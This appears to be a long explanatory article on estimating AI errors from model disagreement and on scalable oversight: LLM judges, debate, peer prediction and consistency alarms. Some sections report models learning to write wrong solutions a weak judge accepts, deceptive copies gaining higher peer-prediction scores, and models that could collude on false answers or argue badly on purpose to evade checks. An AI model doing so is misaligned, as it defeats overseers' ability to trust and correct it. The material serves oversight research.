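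The standard version still assumes that ratings are independent once the right answer is fixed. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) tested this assumption on repeated answers from single models. Seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters decided whether each of 250 human-labelled solutions to reasoning problems matched a reference answer. Each model judged every solution ten times under each of three prompts.

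The repeated ratings were far from independent. On the 150 items drawn from a set with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, the correlation between two ratings of the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. By the formula Kohli used for nine different models, ten ratings were therefore equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would have been equivalent to no more than two.

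A latent class model that ignored this correlation underestimated the AI model's total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. Its 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted solutions never contained the value from the human labels. An underestimate is expected because, when a model accepts a wrong solution ten times out of ten, the calculation treats the verdicts as independent evidence and classifies the solution as right.

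Zhang and Martinez's alternative gives each item its own chance of acceptance, drawn from a beta distribution, and adds one parameter for the correlation. On the balanced set, this raised the share of 95% intervals that contained the human value to 90%, both for wrong acceptances and for the proportion of right solutions. The standard version needs three ratings per item, while this one generally needs five, because with four ratings two different sets of error rates can produce the same counts. If a model never changes its answer, repeated ratings cannot show whether it is accurate or only consistent.

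The results also depend on how much more often a model accepts right solutions than wrong ones. Under one prompt, the smallest model, gemma-3-1b-it, accepted 88% of the right solutions and 79% of the wrong ones. When the gap is that narrow, labelling some of the solutions improves the estimate of how many are right overall but does little to improve verdicts on the unlabelled ones.

This model describes repeated answers from one language model. A panel of different language models would probably need more than one correlation, since some pairs share many more errors than others.

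Labels make the problem much easier. If even part of the set is labelled, Zhang and Martinez no longer have to assume that the model does better than guessing. With more labels, a program can be trained to judge when to trust each model. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (Kallem, 2026) used about 3,200 labelled questions to train a program that chooses among three small models' answers, mainly by how similar the answers are. On 800 test questions, its average accuracy was 8.1 percentage points higher than a majority vote's and 4.6 points higher than the best single model's.

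### Two copies of the same network

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found a simpler rule for image recognition in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*. When they trained two neural networks with the same design on the same images, the networks disagreed on new, unlabelled images about as often as each one was wrong. The two networks differed only in their random starting values or in the order in which they received the training images.

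Jiang and colleagues tested this on small photographs of animals and vehicles and on pictures of house numbers. The true error rate was usually between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate. The two rates stayed within about 30% of each other even for networks that got half or more of the images wrong. This is surprising because copies trained on the same images might be expected to make nearly the same mistakes and seldom disagree.

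Calibration explains why the disagreement rate matches the error rate. If many copies of a model are trained, the share that choose a label can be treated as the group's confidence in it. The group is calibrated if labels chosen by 70% of the copies are right 70% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. On images where 70% of the copies answer "cat" and 30% answer "dog", two random copies agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. If the group is calibrated, a random copy is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, which is also 0.58, so disagreement and error are both 42%. For a calibrated group, the two rates must be equal when averaged over all images and many training runs.

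The rule doesn't carry over to models from different developers. The pair in the running example would need an error rate of 36% to satisfy it, while its true error rate is 30%. That single disagreement rate supports very different estimates, depending on what one assumes about two equally accurate models:

| Assumption | Error rate implied by 36% disagreement |
|---|---|
| They never miss the same question | 18% |
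| Their errors are independent | 20% |
| They behave like calibrated copies | 36% |
| True rate in the running example | 30% |

The more errors two models share, the more errors a given amount of disagreement implies.

Calibration can also fail when the images change. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one style of picture (photographs, paintings, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the others. For networks first trained on a large general collection of images, the rule held approximately except when networks trained on photographs were tested on cartoons or sketches, and when those trained on sketches were tested on photographs.

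Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, argued that the method is circular. The error rate and the disagreement rate can differ by no more than a particular measure of calibration error, but measuring calibration on new data requires the labels that the method was supposed to replace. They also found that users can't assume calibration carries over from old data to new, because groups of networks were less well calibrated where their members disagreed more, even on familiar kinds of image. The estimate is therefore least dependable when disagreement is high, which is when a user most needs it.

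They also showed that the theorem depends little on having multiple copies. The expected disagreement rate is the error rate that the group would have if its confidence were justified, and the probabilities that a single network assigns to labels give such a rate too. In both cases, the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well justified the confidence is.

### An upper limit for unfamiliar data

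Later researchers tried to find an upper limit on error instead of an exact value. In 2023, Rosenfeld and Garg proposed training a second model, called a critic, to agree with the first on familiar data and to disagree with it as much as possible on new data. The disagreement discrepancy is the difference between the two rates:

discrepancy = disagreement on new data − disagreement on familiar data

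If the critic were always right, the two disagreement rates would be the first model's error rates, and the discrepancy would be the increase in its errors. Nobody has such a critic. But if the trained critic achieves a discrepancy at least as large as a perfect critic's, then

error on new data ≤ error on familiar data + discrepancy

Suppose a model is wrong on 8% of a set of familiar, labeled images. A second model is trained to agree with it on those images and to disagree with it as much as possible on new ones. The two models end up disagreeing on 2% of the familiar images and 30% of the new ones, a difference of 28 percentage points. Adding those 28 points to the 8% error rate gives the bound: the first model is wrong on at most 36% of the new images, before allowing for sampling error.

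The limit depends on finding the largest possible discrepancy. Training adjusts a network in small steps, which requires a score that changes smoothly, but a count of disagreements changes in whole numbers. Researchers therefore optimise a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, proved that a critic can optimise the existing substitutes perfectly and still fail to reach the largest discrepancy. The calculated limit would then be too low and give false reassurance.

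Marchant and colleagues designed a substitute without this flaw. With it, they found a larger discrepancy than with the older ones in almost 80% of the scenarios they tried, all on image benchmarks, and the advantage grew when they chose difficult new data. Their proof covers critics that can represent any function, which real networks can't. Better training also can't establish that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labels, because checking this again requires labels for the new data.

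### Surprise as a warning sign

A reviewer can't use an estimate of overall accuracy to decide which answers to check. The easiest way to choose them is by the model's own uncertainty, measured from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. This method misses confident errors, which are wrong answers to which the model gave a high probability.

In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) propose having a second model, the verifier, read the first model's answer. Without generating any text, the verifier assigns a probability to each token given everything before it. A low probability means that the verifier would have predicted something else. In one example, Llama-3-8B gives 1942 instead of 1941 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and Qwen2.5-7B assigns 1942 a low probability.

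Cross-model perplexity (CMP) averages this surprise over the T tokens of the answer:

CMP = exp(−(1/T) Σ log pₜ)

Here pₜ is the probability the verifier assigns to the answer's t-th token. The higher the CMP, the more suspect the answer. For a one-token answer, CMP is 1.25 if the verifier assigns it a probability of 0.8, and 50 if the probability is 0.02. For a two-token answer with token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, CMP is 10.

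Cross-model entropy (CME) measures how undecided the verifier is at the same positions, whatever token the answer contains:

CME = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v)

The inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. CME is zero when the verifier puts all its probability on one next token and 1.39 when it splits its probability equally among four. A verifier that puts nearly all its probability on the year 1941 gives the answer 1942 a high CMP and a low CME. If the answer is a single letter, CME depends only on the question, not on which letter the first model chose.

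Gorbett and Jana score each signal by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. For a signal with only two values, AUROC is the average of the share of wrong answers it flags and the share of right answers it doesn't flag. In the running example, disagreement flags 210 of one model's 300 wrong answers and doesn't flag 550 of its 700 right ones, so its AUROC is (0.70 + 0.79)/2, or 0.74.

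The tests used seven models with at most 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, a four-option knowledge test, CMP had a mean AUROC of 0.73 over 15 pairs of models, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. For one pair, accuracy differed by 74 percentage points between the least and most suspect fifths of the answers when they were ranked by CMP, and by 23 points when they were ranked by the first model's own entropy.

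Gorbett and Jana also tried a simpler comparison, which did better still. They had the verifier answer each question itself and checked whether its answer matched the first model's. The table gives mean AUROC for pairs in which the verifier was more than 5 points more accurate than the first model. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, asked here with and without a passage to read, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

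| Signal | MMLU | TriviaQA, with passage | TriviaQA, no passage | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model's own entropy | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| CMP | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| CME | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Variety in ten answers from the first model | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Match with the verifier's own answer | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

Comparing answers takes more computing than CMP when the answers are long, because the verifier has to write its own solution one token at a time, whereas CMP has it read an existing one in a single pass. On a multiple-choice test the verifier writes only one letter, so CMP saves little. CMP does save computing on GSM8K, but its signal there is poor.

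A likely reason is that the verifier reads the first model's working before it reaches the result, and a wrong number is unsurprising after a wrong step. Gorbett and Jana also tried CMP on the final number alone, and it worked slightly less well for deciding which questions to pass to a stronger model. A verifier that solves the problem itself isn't influenced by the first model's steps. Two wrong answers are also less likely to match on a mathematics problem than on a question with four options. Strong verifiers explain part of the 0.90, but the comparison still scored 0.92 when Qwen2.5-7B, with 90% accuracy, checked OLMo-3-7B, with 84%.

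CMP failed badly in one case, when Qwen2.5-7B checked Mistral-7B's answers to TriviaQA questions that came with a passage. CMP's AUROC was 0.42, which means it tended to rate right answers as more suspect than wrong ones. Mistral's own entropy had an AUROC of 0.85 on the same answers. The two models were almost equally accurate, at 65% and 64%, and Gorbett and Jana conclude that Qwen shared Mistral's gaps in knowledge.

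Shared gaps may not be the whole explanation. Mistral's perplexity on its own tokens, which involves no second model, had an AUROC of only 0.30 on this test. That suggests a problem with perplexity as a measure of these answers, perhaps because it penalises unusual wording as well as wrong content. Gorbett and Jana acknowledge that CMP has this weakness. CME, which depends less on the exact words, scored 0.77 for the same pair.

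The verifier doesn't always have to be stronger. On MMLU, CMP's performance was unrelated to the difference in accuracy between the two models, and its best result, 0.90, came from OLMo-3-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, which are about the same size. On TriviaQA with a passage, CMP performed better when the verifier's lead in accuracy was larger. Gorbett and Jana didn't test a verifier that was less accurate than the model it was checking.

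### Sampling answers from several models

CMP needs the verifier's token probabilities, which developers of closed models often withhold. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, use only the text of the answers. They ask each model the same question more than once and measure how similar in meaning the answers are, on a scale where 1 means identical. Three quantities follow:

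- self-disagreement = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers
- total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between its answers and those of the panel
- cross-model part = total uncertainty − self-disagreement

A model that always repeats the same wrong answer has no self-disagreement. If its average similarity to the panel's answers is 0.3, its total uncertainty is 0.7, all from the cross-model part. The calculation resembles the earlier one for excess disagreement, but it subtracts one model's self-disagreement instead of the average of both. The cross-model part can therefore be negative when the other models are more consistent.

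Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, including answering questions, translating and summarising. They compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of the five, so both methods used ten. Total uncertainty identified wrong answers better on average on every task. AUROC rose by 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, and by 0.13 on translation from German.

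The improvement in practice was smaller. When a system withheld the most suspect 20% of its answers, ranking them by total uncertainty instead of self-disagreement raised the accuracy of the remaining answers from 66.2% to 69.2% on HotpotQA, but lowered it from 75% to 73% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Another model, Llama-3-70B, judged which answers were right, so its mistakes affect all these results.

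Comparing a model's answers with a second model's helped most when the first model's own answers were most consistent. Among the 5% of answers with the least self-disagreement, cross-model disagreement was clearly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. It distinguished them less well when the first model was inconsistent. An earlier proposal by Xue and colleagues saved money by consulting a second model only when the first was moderately uncertain, which would miss these confident errors.

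Disagreement was also a better guide to errors on tasks where the models tended to be right on the same questions. When models are right on different questions, a right answer from one often differs from wrong answers by the others, which causes a false alarm. Disagreement is most reliable when models give the same answer when they are right and different answers when they are wrong. It is a weak guide for summaries, since many different summaries of one article can be good.

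Newer models have long since replaced GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most capable models in these two studies. Hamidieh and colleagues tested both on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. For GPT-4o, total uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.70 and self-disagreement had 0.59. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 0.58 and 0.53, little better than guessing.

It is an open question whether the results hold for the frontier models of late 2026, and a high AUROC wouldn't show how useful the flags are. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions, the first with 95% accuracy and the second with 90%. Both are wrong on 25 questions, and they give the same wrong answer on 15 of those. Disagreement flags 35 of the first model's 50 errors and 75 of its 950 right answers, for an AUROC of 0.81. This is higher than the 0.74 in the running example, but only 32% of the flagged answers are wrong, compared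 with 58% there. As models improve, a reviewer has to read more right answers for each error found, even if the AUROC doesn't fall.

### A silent fault in migrated software

Many errors in ordinary work produce no error message. Grynets and colleagues could measure how often this happened in a database project because they could compare translated code with the original system. They ran 216 pieces of Oracle code on a real Oracle database, then had language models translate them for PostgreSQL. An automated process installed each translation, ran test scenarios it had generated, and sent failures back for repair.

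In the second of two full runs, this process accepted 114 translations. A comparison with Oracle's behavior showed that 25 of these were wrong or impossible to verify. One treated two collections of values as unequal when Oracle treated them as equal. Another changed a row that Oracle would have left alone. A third called the wrong procedure and finished without an error where Oracle would have stopped with one.

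The wrong translation that was found only because a second model disagreed was also a silent fault. Grynets and colleagues point out that comparing two models' outputs requires nothing extra once both have done the same task. But they report only one case, so we can't tell how many of the 25 doubtful translations a second model would have exposed.

Such a comparison could have missed another fault in the project. After the researchers corrected the instructions for a group of 11 related pieces of code, the number accepted rose from 5 to 10, but five of the newly accepted translations were wrong. In Oracle, deleting an item from a collection leaves a gap in the numbering, and the translated code closed the gap. Every piece ran without an error message. If a second model had also closed the gap, it would have agreed with the first. Running the whole file on both databases revealed the difference.

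## Using disagreement to oversee models with other models

People who oversee AI models often have no test that can settle doubts about an answer, whereas the team that translated database code could run both databases. They can't read every answer from a model that produces a million a day, and some answers, such as a long proof, may be too hard for anyone available to check. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Many developers now have a second model grade the first one's answers.

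Comparing models helps an overseer with limited time choose which answers to read. It doesn't show whether an answer is correct, and it doesn't flag errors that the models share.

### When a judge resembles the model it marks

An AI judge without an answer key relies on its own knowledge, so it will accept any error it would have made itself. Goel and colleagues measured this effect on 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions. They put each question to 39 models twice, once with answer options and once without. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong. The multiple-choice answers were used to measure each model's accuracy and, through CAPA, its similarity to each judge.

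Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them more, with an average correlation of 0.84. Ability explains part of this, since weak models deserve lower scores and also resemble strong judges less. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, and was statistically significant for all nine judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

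Both of those scores are also far above the models' measured accuracy, so the judge must have passed many wrong answers. *SLMJury* (2026) reports the same leniency in small judges. Of the mistakes its three best judges made, 60% to 65% were wrong answers accepted as correct.

Goel and colleagues call the pattern affinity bias, after the tendency of human interviewers to prefer candidates like themselves. But shared errors can produce the same pattern even if the judge doesn't favour similar models. As a remedy, rewriting all the answers in one style might reduce favouritism, but it would leave the shared errors in place.

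### Why judges overrate weak models and underrate strong ones

Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company on the HELM leaderboard as a judge, grading the other models against its answers. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

The categories of the running example show why. A judge of this kind passes an answer if it matches its own. It passes the 550 answers that both models get right and the 90 shared errors, so it awards a score of 64%. It has given 90 undeserved points, and it has withheld a point wherever the marked model was right and the judge was wrong. Therefore, with both terms on the right as shares of all questions,

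awarded score − true accuracy = shared errors − questions only the marked model gets right

Exactly one model is right on 300 questions. The result depends on how these divide between the two:

| | Weaker model marked | Equal models | Stronger model marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the marked model is right | 50 | 150 | 250 |
| Only the judge is right | 250 | 150 | 50 |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 70% | 60% |
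| Marked model's true accuracy | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Score awarded | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| Error in the score | +4 points | −6 points | −16 points |

The awarded score is the rate at which the two models agree, so it is the same in all three cases. Even a perfect model would score no higher than the judge's accuracy. Here the judge starts to overrate the other model once the judge's lead in accuracy exceeds 12 points. If the two models shared more errors, the overrating would start at a smaller lead.

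Kim and colleagues advise testers to calibrate each pair of judge and model on questions with known answers. A correction that works for one pair may not work for another, because both terms in the formula depend on the pair.

A judge that reads an answer before marking it can depart from this pattern, since it may recognise a solution it couldn't have found or accept a mistake it wouldn't have made. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the much weaker Qwen 2.5 7B more than a point lower on MT-Bench than the average judge did. On another test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated only its own replies more generously than the average judge did.

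### What a mixed panel can fix

An obvious remedy is to use judges from several families. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the judge's family matters by having Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 models compare replies to 194 prompts. Qwen's replies were the best, so the Qwen judge could prefer them without being biased. To separate bias from quality, the study kept the replies fixed and changed the judge. Qwen's replies received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three.

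Every model family gained 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points from having a related judge. The effect remained after adjusting for length, style and human preferences, but it shrank by 61% after adjusting for how predictable each reply was to the judge, which suggests that judges prefer familiar text. These models date from 2024, and their verdicts were unstable. Swapping the order of the two replies changed the winner in 55% of comparisons.

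The average gain of 6.7 points is larger than most of the gaps between adjacent models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot ranking. Remeli and Hardt, by contrast, found that correcting for style and family had little effect on their rankings, but they had left out models whose accuracies were less than a point apart. Family bias can therefore reorder models with similar scores, even if it rarely changes the order of models that are far apart.

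A panel of judges from different model families dilutes any one family's preferences, but it can't remove errors that all the families share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tests this by comparing three ordinary AI judges with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts and write no text. All five judged the same 5,003 items, which people had already rated.

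When Jev was confidently wrong, the ordinary judges gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Sending only the uncertain verdicts to a second judge saved money, but it beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, and more expensive judges did not help. Some of these errors may not be real mistakes. On most rating scales, nearly all the judges gave lower marks than people had, perhaps because the human raters followed conventions that the instructions did not mention.

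Other results also show that variety has limits. In Kohli's panel, going from five judges to nine added only about 0.2 independent votes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that mixing model families did not make errors independent when all the judges had the same prompt. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), AI judges' ratings of a reply's wordiness correlated at 0.87 with its length, while human ratings correlated at only 0.44. Adding more judges whose ratings follow length this closely would make the panel more unanimous without bringing it closer to human ratings.

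Some evidence favours panels. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that panels improved performance by up to 15%. However, the paper mainly measured consistency, such as whether a judge's preferences contradict one another, and a panel can become more consistent without being right more often.

### Testing the judges for consistency

An overseer who uses models to judge other models still needs a way to check the judges. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) proposes an alarm that does this without an answer key. The overseer sets a minimum standard, and the alarm sounds if the judges' verdicts prove that at least one judge falls below it.

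The simplest alarm goes off when the judges' disagreement rate exceeds the sum of the error rates that the standard allows. In the running example, the judges disagree 36% of the time. That would set off the alarm at a standard of 85% accuracy, where the limit is 30%, but not at 80%, where the limit is 40%, even though both models are only 70% accurate and fail either standard.

A fuller version sets a standard for each type of verdict, because a judge can be accurate overall and still miss nearly every tie:

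1. Count how often each judge gave each verdict. A stricter version also counts how often each combination of verdicts occurred.
2. List every possible make-up of the unknown answer key. For 25 comparisons with three possible verdicts, there are 351.
3. For each one, check whether both judges could have met the standard, given the counts.
4. Sound the alarm if the answer is no in every case.

*A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024) describes an earlier version for yes-or-no verdicts, with three models grading a fourth one's arithmetic. The 2025 example uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, graded by GPT-4 and by the combined vote of the benchmark's creators. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm sounds for any standard above about 46%.

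The published counts don't support that figure. Call the graders X and Y and the two replies A and B. The graders agreed on 16 comparisons and disagreed on nine. Suppose they were right whenever they agreed, and that Y was right in seven of the disputes, all wins for B, while X was right in the other two, both ties. Then X recognised 10 of B's 17 wins (59%), Y recognised 3 of the 5 ties (60%), and neither made any other mistake. Both graders exceed 50% on every type of verdict, so an alarm set at 50% should not have gone off. These counts justify an alarm only for standards above two thirds.

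The method can't raise a false alarm if the questions have right answers and the calculation is correct, because it raises an alarm only when no possible answer key would let every judge pass. But it catches only large failures and, like any comparison of answers, can't show which judge is at fault or reveal errors the judges share.

### Debate before a weaker judge

The alarm can't settle a dispute between models. Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, is an attempt to do so. Two equally capable models argue for different answers and produce evidence against each other, and a weaker judge, either a person or another model, picks the winner. The method relies on false claims being harder to defend than true ones when an able opponent is looking for flaws.

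Debate can save a judge work. For example, two models might give different totals for 1,024 invoices, too many for the judge to add up. Each model states a subtotal for each half of the invoices. Because the totals differ, the subtotals must differ for at least one half. The models then split that half in the same way, and after ten rounds they disagree about a single invoice, which the judge can read. If one model has been truthful throughout, the invoice shows that the other was wrong.

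According to the summary of the 2018 result in *The Oversight Game* (2025), debate can in theory let a judge with limited computing time settle any question in PSPACE, if both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Real debaters don't play perfectly, and many questions don't divide into parts as neatly as a sum does.

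In early experiments, debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but helped less when the judge could read it too. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied the harder case, in which the judge sees everything. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge saw responses only from the model that had written the solution.

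The critic helped in three of five combinations of models. It raised the average of the judge's F1 scores for right and wrong solutions by 14 to 16 points, though only by 7 in one combination with a simpler prompt. In these three combinations, the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

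In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checks the critic's objections. With only five combinations, they can't separate the effect of these conditions from that of the models' general ability.

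People may benefit from debate more reliably than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known scientific and technical topics. In the main experiment, participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas consultancy produced no improvement.

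Accuracy started below 50% because the design ensured that about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. The two percentages correspond to 38 and 53 of 92 people, so the final accuracy is not clearly better than chance. The result shows that debate can correct false beliefs, but not that people who have read a debate are reliable judges.

AI judges gave mixed results in the same study. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance. Panels of AI judges did not do significantly better after a debate, even when they had more members. In panels made up of copies of one model, a minority with the right answer gave in to the majority more often than a minority with the wrong answer did. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, which is a reason to vary the judges even if their errors remain correlated.

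Debate is also vulnerable to rhetoric. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. Rewriting one side's arguments to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing of the case moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether it was right or wrong. The study used only four stories. It also kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the average effect of such tricks is probably smaller. In a real debate, both sides could also use them.

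The risk grows when developers train models to win, because training rewards whatever persuades the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, using verdicts from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

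When the same model was also trained as a critic, the judge remained about as reliable as before, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak, which matters because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. But in early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. A limit of 150 words or fewer prevented this but left the critic less room to explain real errors.

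### Rewarding answers that help to predict others

In peer prediction, nobody has to decide which answer is right. Economists developed it to reward honest reports that they couldn't verify. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models:

1. Several models, the participants, answer the same question.
2. A separate model, the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer, the target.
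3. The expert reads another participant's answer, the source, and estimates the probability of the target again.
4. The source earns a score equal to log P(target given source) − log P(target). The procedure repeats this for every pair of participants and averages the results.

If the source raises the probability of the target from 0.2 to 0.5, its score is log 2.5, or 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, its score is −0.69. The method assumes that an informed answer helps predict other answers more than an uninformed one does. Someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while someone who has failed can't easily predict the right solution.

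Qiu and colleagues state a theorem for participants and experts who share expectations about how answers are related. Under this condition, no participant can gain by lying if everyone else is honest, and no other stable arrangement gives participants higher scores. They also prove an approximate version for large, varied groups whose expectations differ. But other arrangements may score as highly as honesty. If every participant swapped "yes" and "no" and the expert's expectations matched the swap, the answers would predict one another equally well and participants would earn the same scores.

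In the main experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with higher peer prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model had only 135 million parameters. Training with a 7-billion-parameter AI judge instead of these scores worked less well.

Small experts often did better than large ones at detecting deception. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong expert can work out the answer alone, so the source has little effect on its prediction, whereas a weak expert relies on the source, which makes it clear whether the source was helpful. An overseer might therefore be able to evaluate models using a much weaker one.

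However, the scores are a poor guide to individual answers. Their correlation with correctness was 0.19 with the best expert and −0.16 with the largest expert. Such correlations tend to be low when an answer can only be right or wrong, but that doesn't explain a negative one. The correlation between average score and average accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. For now, peer prediction is better suited to comparing models in subjects where it has been tested than to approving individual answers.

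### When untrustworthy models agree

The strongest objection to all these methods is that models may agree when they are wrong. Models with similar training can repeat the same falsehood, and models that share an aim to mislead could deliberately give the same false answer. Comparing their answers would then not reveal the error. Assigning models opposite sides in a debate would still produce an argument, but a debater that shared the aim to mislead could deliberately argue badly. The objection becomes more serious if more capable models make more similar mistakes, as measurements up to 2025 suggest.

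Qiu and colleagues tested a simple case with four copies of one model, some of them instructed to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive copy scored lower than the honest ones. When two or three copies were deceptive, they scored higher, so the method rewarded deception. With a much smaller expert, the honest copies still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, but results were mixed with three. The deceptive copies were following a prompt and did not coordinate, so the experiment doesn't show what models with a common aim of their own would do.

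Disagreement still exposes errors that the models don't share, whatever caused them. Comparing two models' answers will expose most of the misleading ones if the models are usually right and mislead independently of each other, but none if they always give the same false answers to the same questions.

An overseer can't tell from the models' answers which of these cases applies, so the overseer still needs to use outside evidence to check a random sample of the answers the models agree on. If nobody can check even a sample, the overseer can't measure how reliable the models' agreement is.

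## Training on the questions where models disagree

Once experts have settled disputes between models, a developer can use the right answers to train a model as well as to test one. A right answer from a person or another outside source is called a label. Labels usually cost far more than running the models, so developers need to know whether labeling a disputed question improves a model more than labeling any other question.

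The running example suggests that it does. Each model makes 300 errors, 210 of them in the disagreement set and 90 in the agreement set. A model is therefore wrong on 58% of the 360 disputed questions and 14% of the 640 agreed ones. A developer who labels 100 disputed questions will find about 58 of that model's errors, compared with about 30 from labelling 100 questions drawn at random from the whole test.

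The advantage can grow as models improve. In the earlier pair, with accuracies of 95% and 90%, the stronger model is wrong on 32% of the disputed questions, more than six times its 5% error rate on all questions.

Training on a corrected error helps only if the correction carries over to other questions, and learning the date of one obscure battle may not improve any other answer. The disagreement set also contains none of the 90 errors the models share, so labelling every dispute would leave those errors uncorrected.

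### Query by committee

Query by committee, the 1992 method of Seung and colleagues, turns this idea into a procedure:

1. Train several models on the labels available so far. They can differ in their random starting values, their training settings or the part of the data they learn from, according to *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025).
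2. Have every model answer a large pool of unlabelled questions.
3. Rank the questions by how strongly the models disagree.
4. Ask a person to label the questions at the top of the ranking.
5. Add the new labels to the training data, retrain the models and repeat.

The procedure is meant to shrink the set of all models that fit the labels collected so far, which *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) calls the version space. Suppose 1,024 candidate rules fit the existing labels and exactly one is right. If every new question splits the remaining candidates in half, ten labels are enough to find the right one. If a question splits them nine to one, its label will usually eliminate only a tenth of them.

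This reasoning assumes that one candidate is right about everything and that every label is correct. Language models seldom meet the first condition, and ambiguous questions violate the second. Committee members can keep disagreeing about an ambiguous question no matter how many labels the developer buys. If all the members share an error, they don't disagree on the questions it affects, so those questions are never selected for labeling.

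Committees often rank questions by vote entropy, the measure that He and colleagues used to choose cases for their experts. With two models it has only two possible values, one for agreement and one for disagreement, so it can't rank the 360 disputes. Their probabilities can. For a yes-or-no question, let p and q be the probabilities that the two models give to "yes", and let m be their average. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

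JSD = ½ [KL(p ‖ m) + KL(q ‖ m)]

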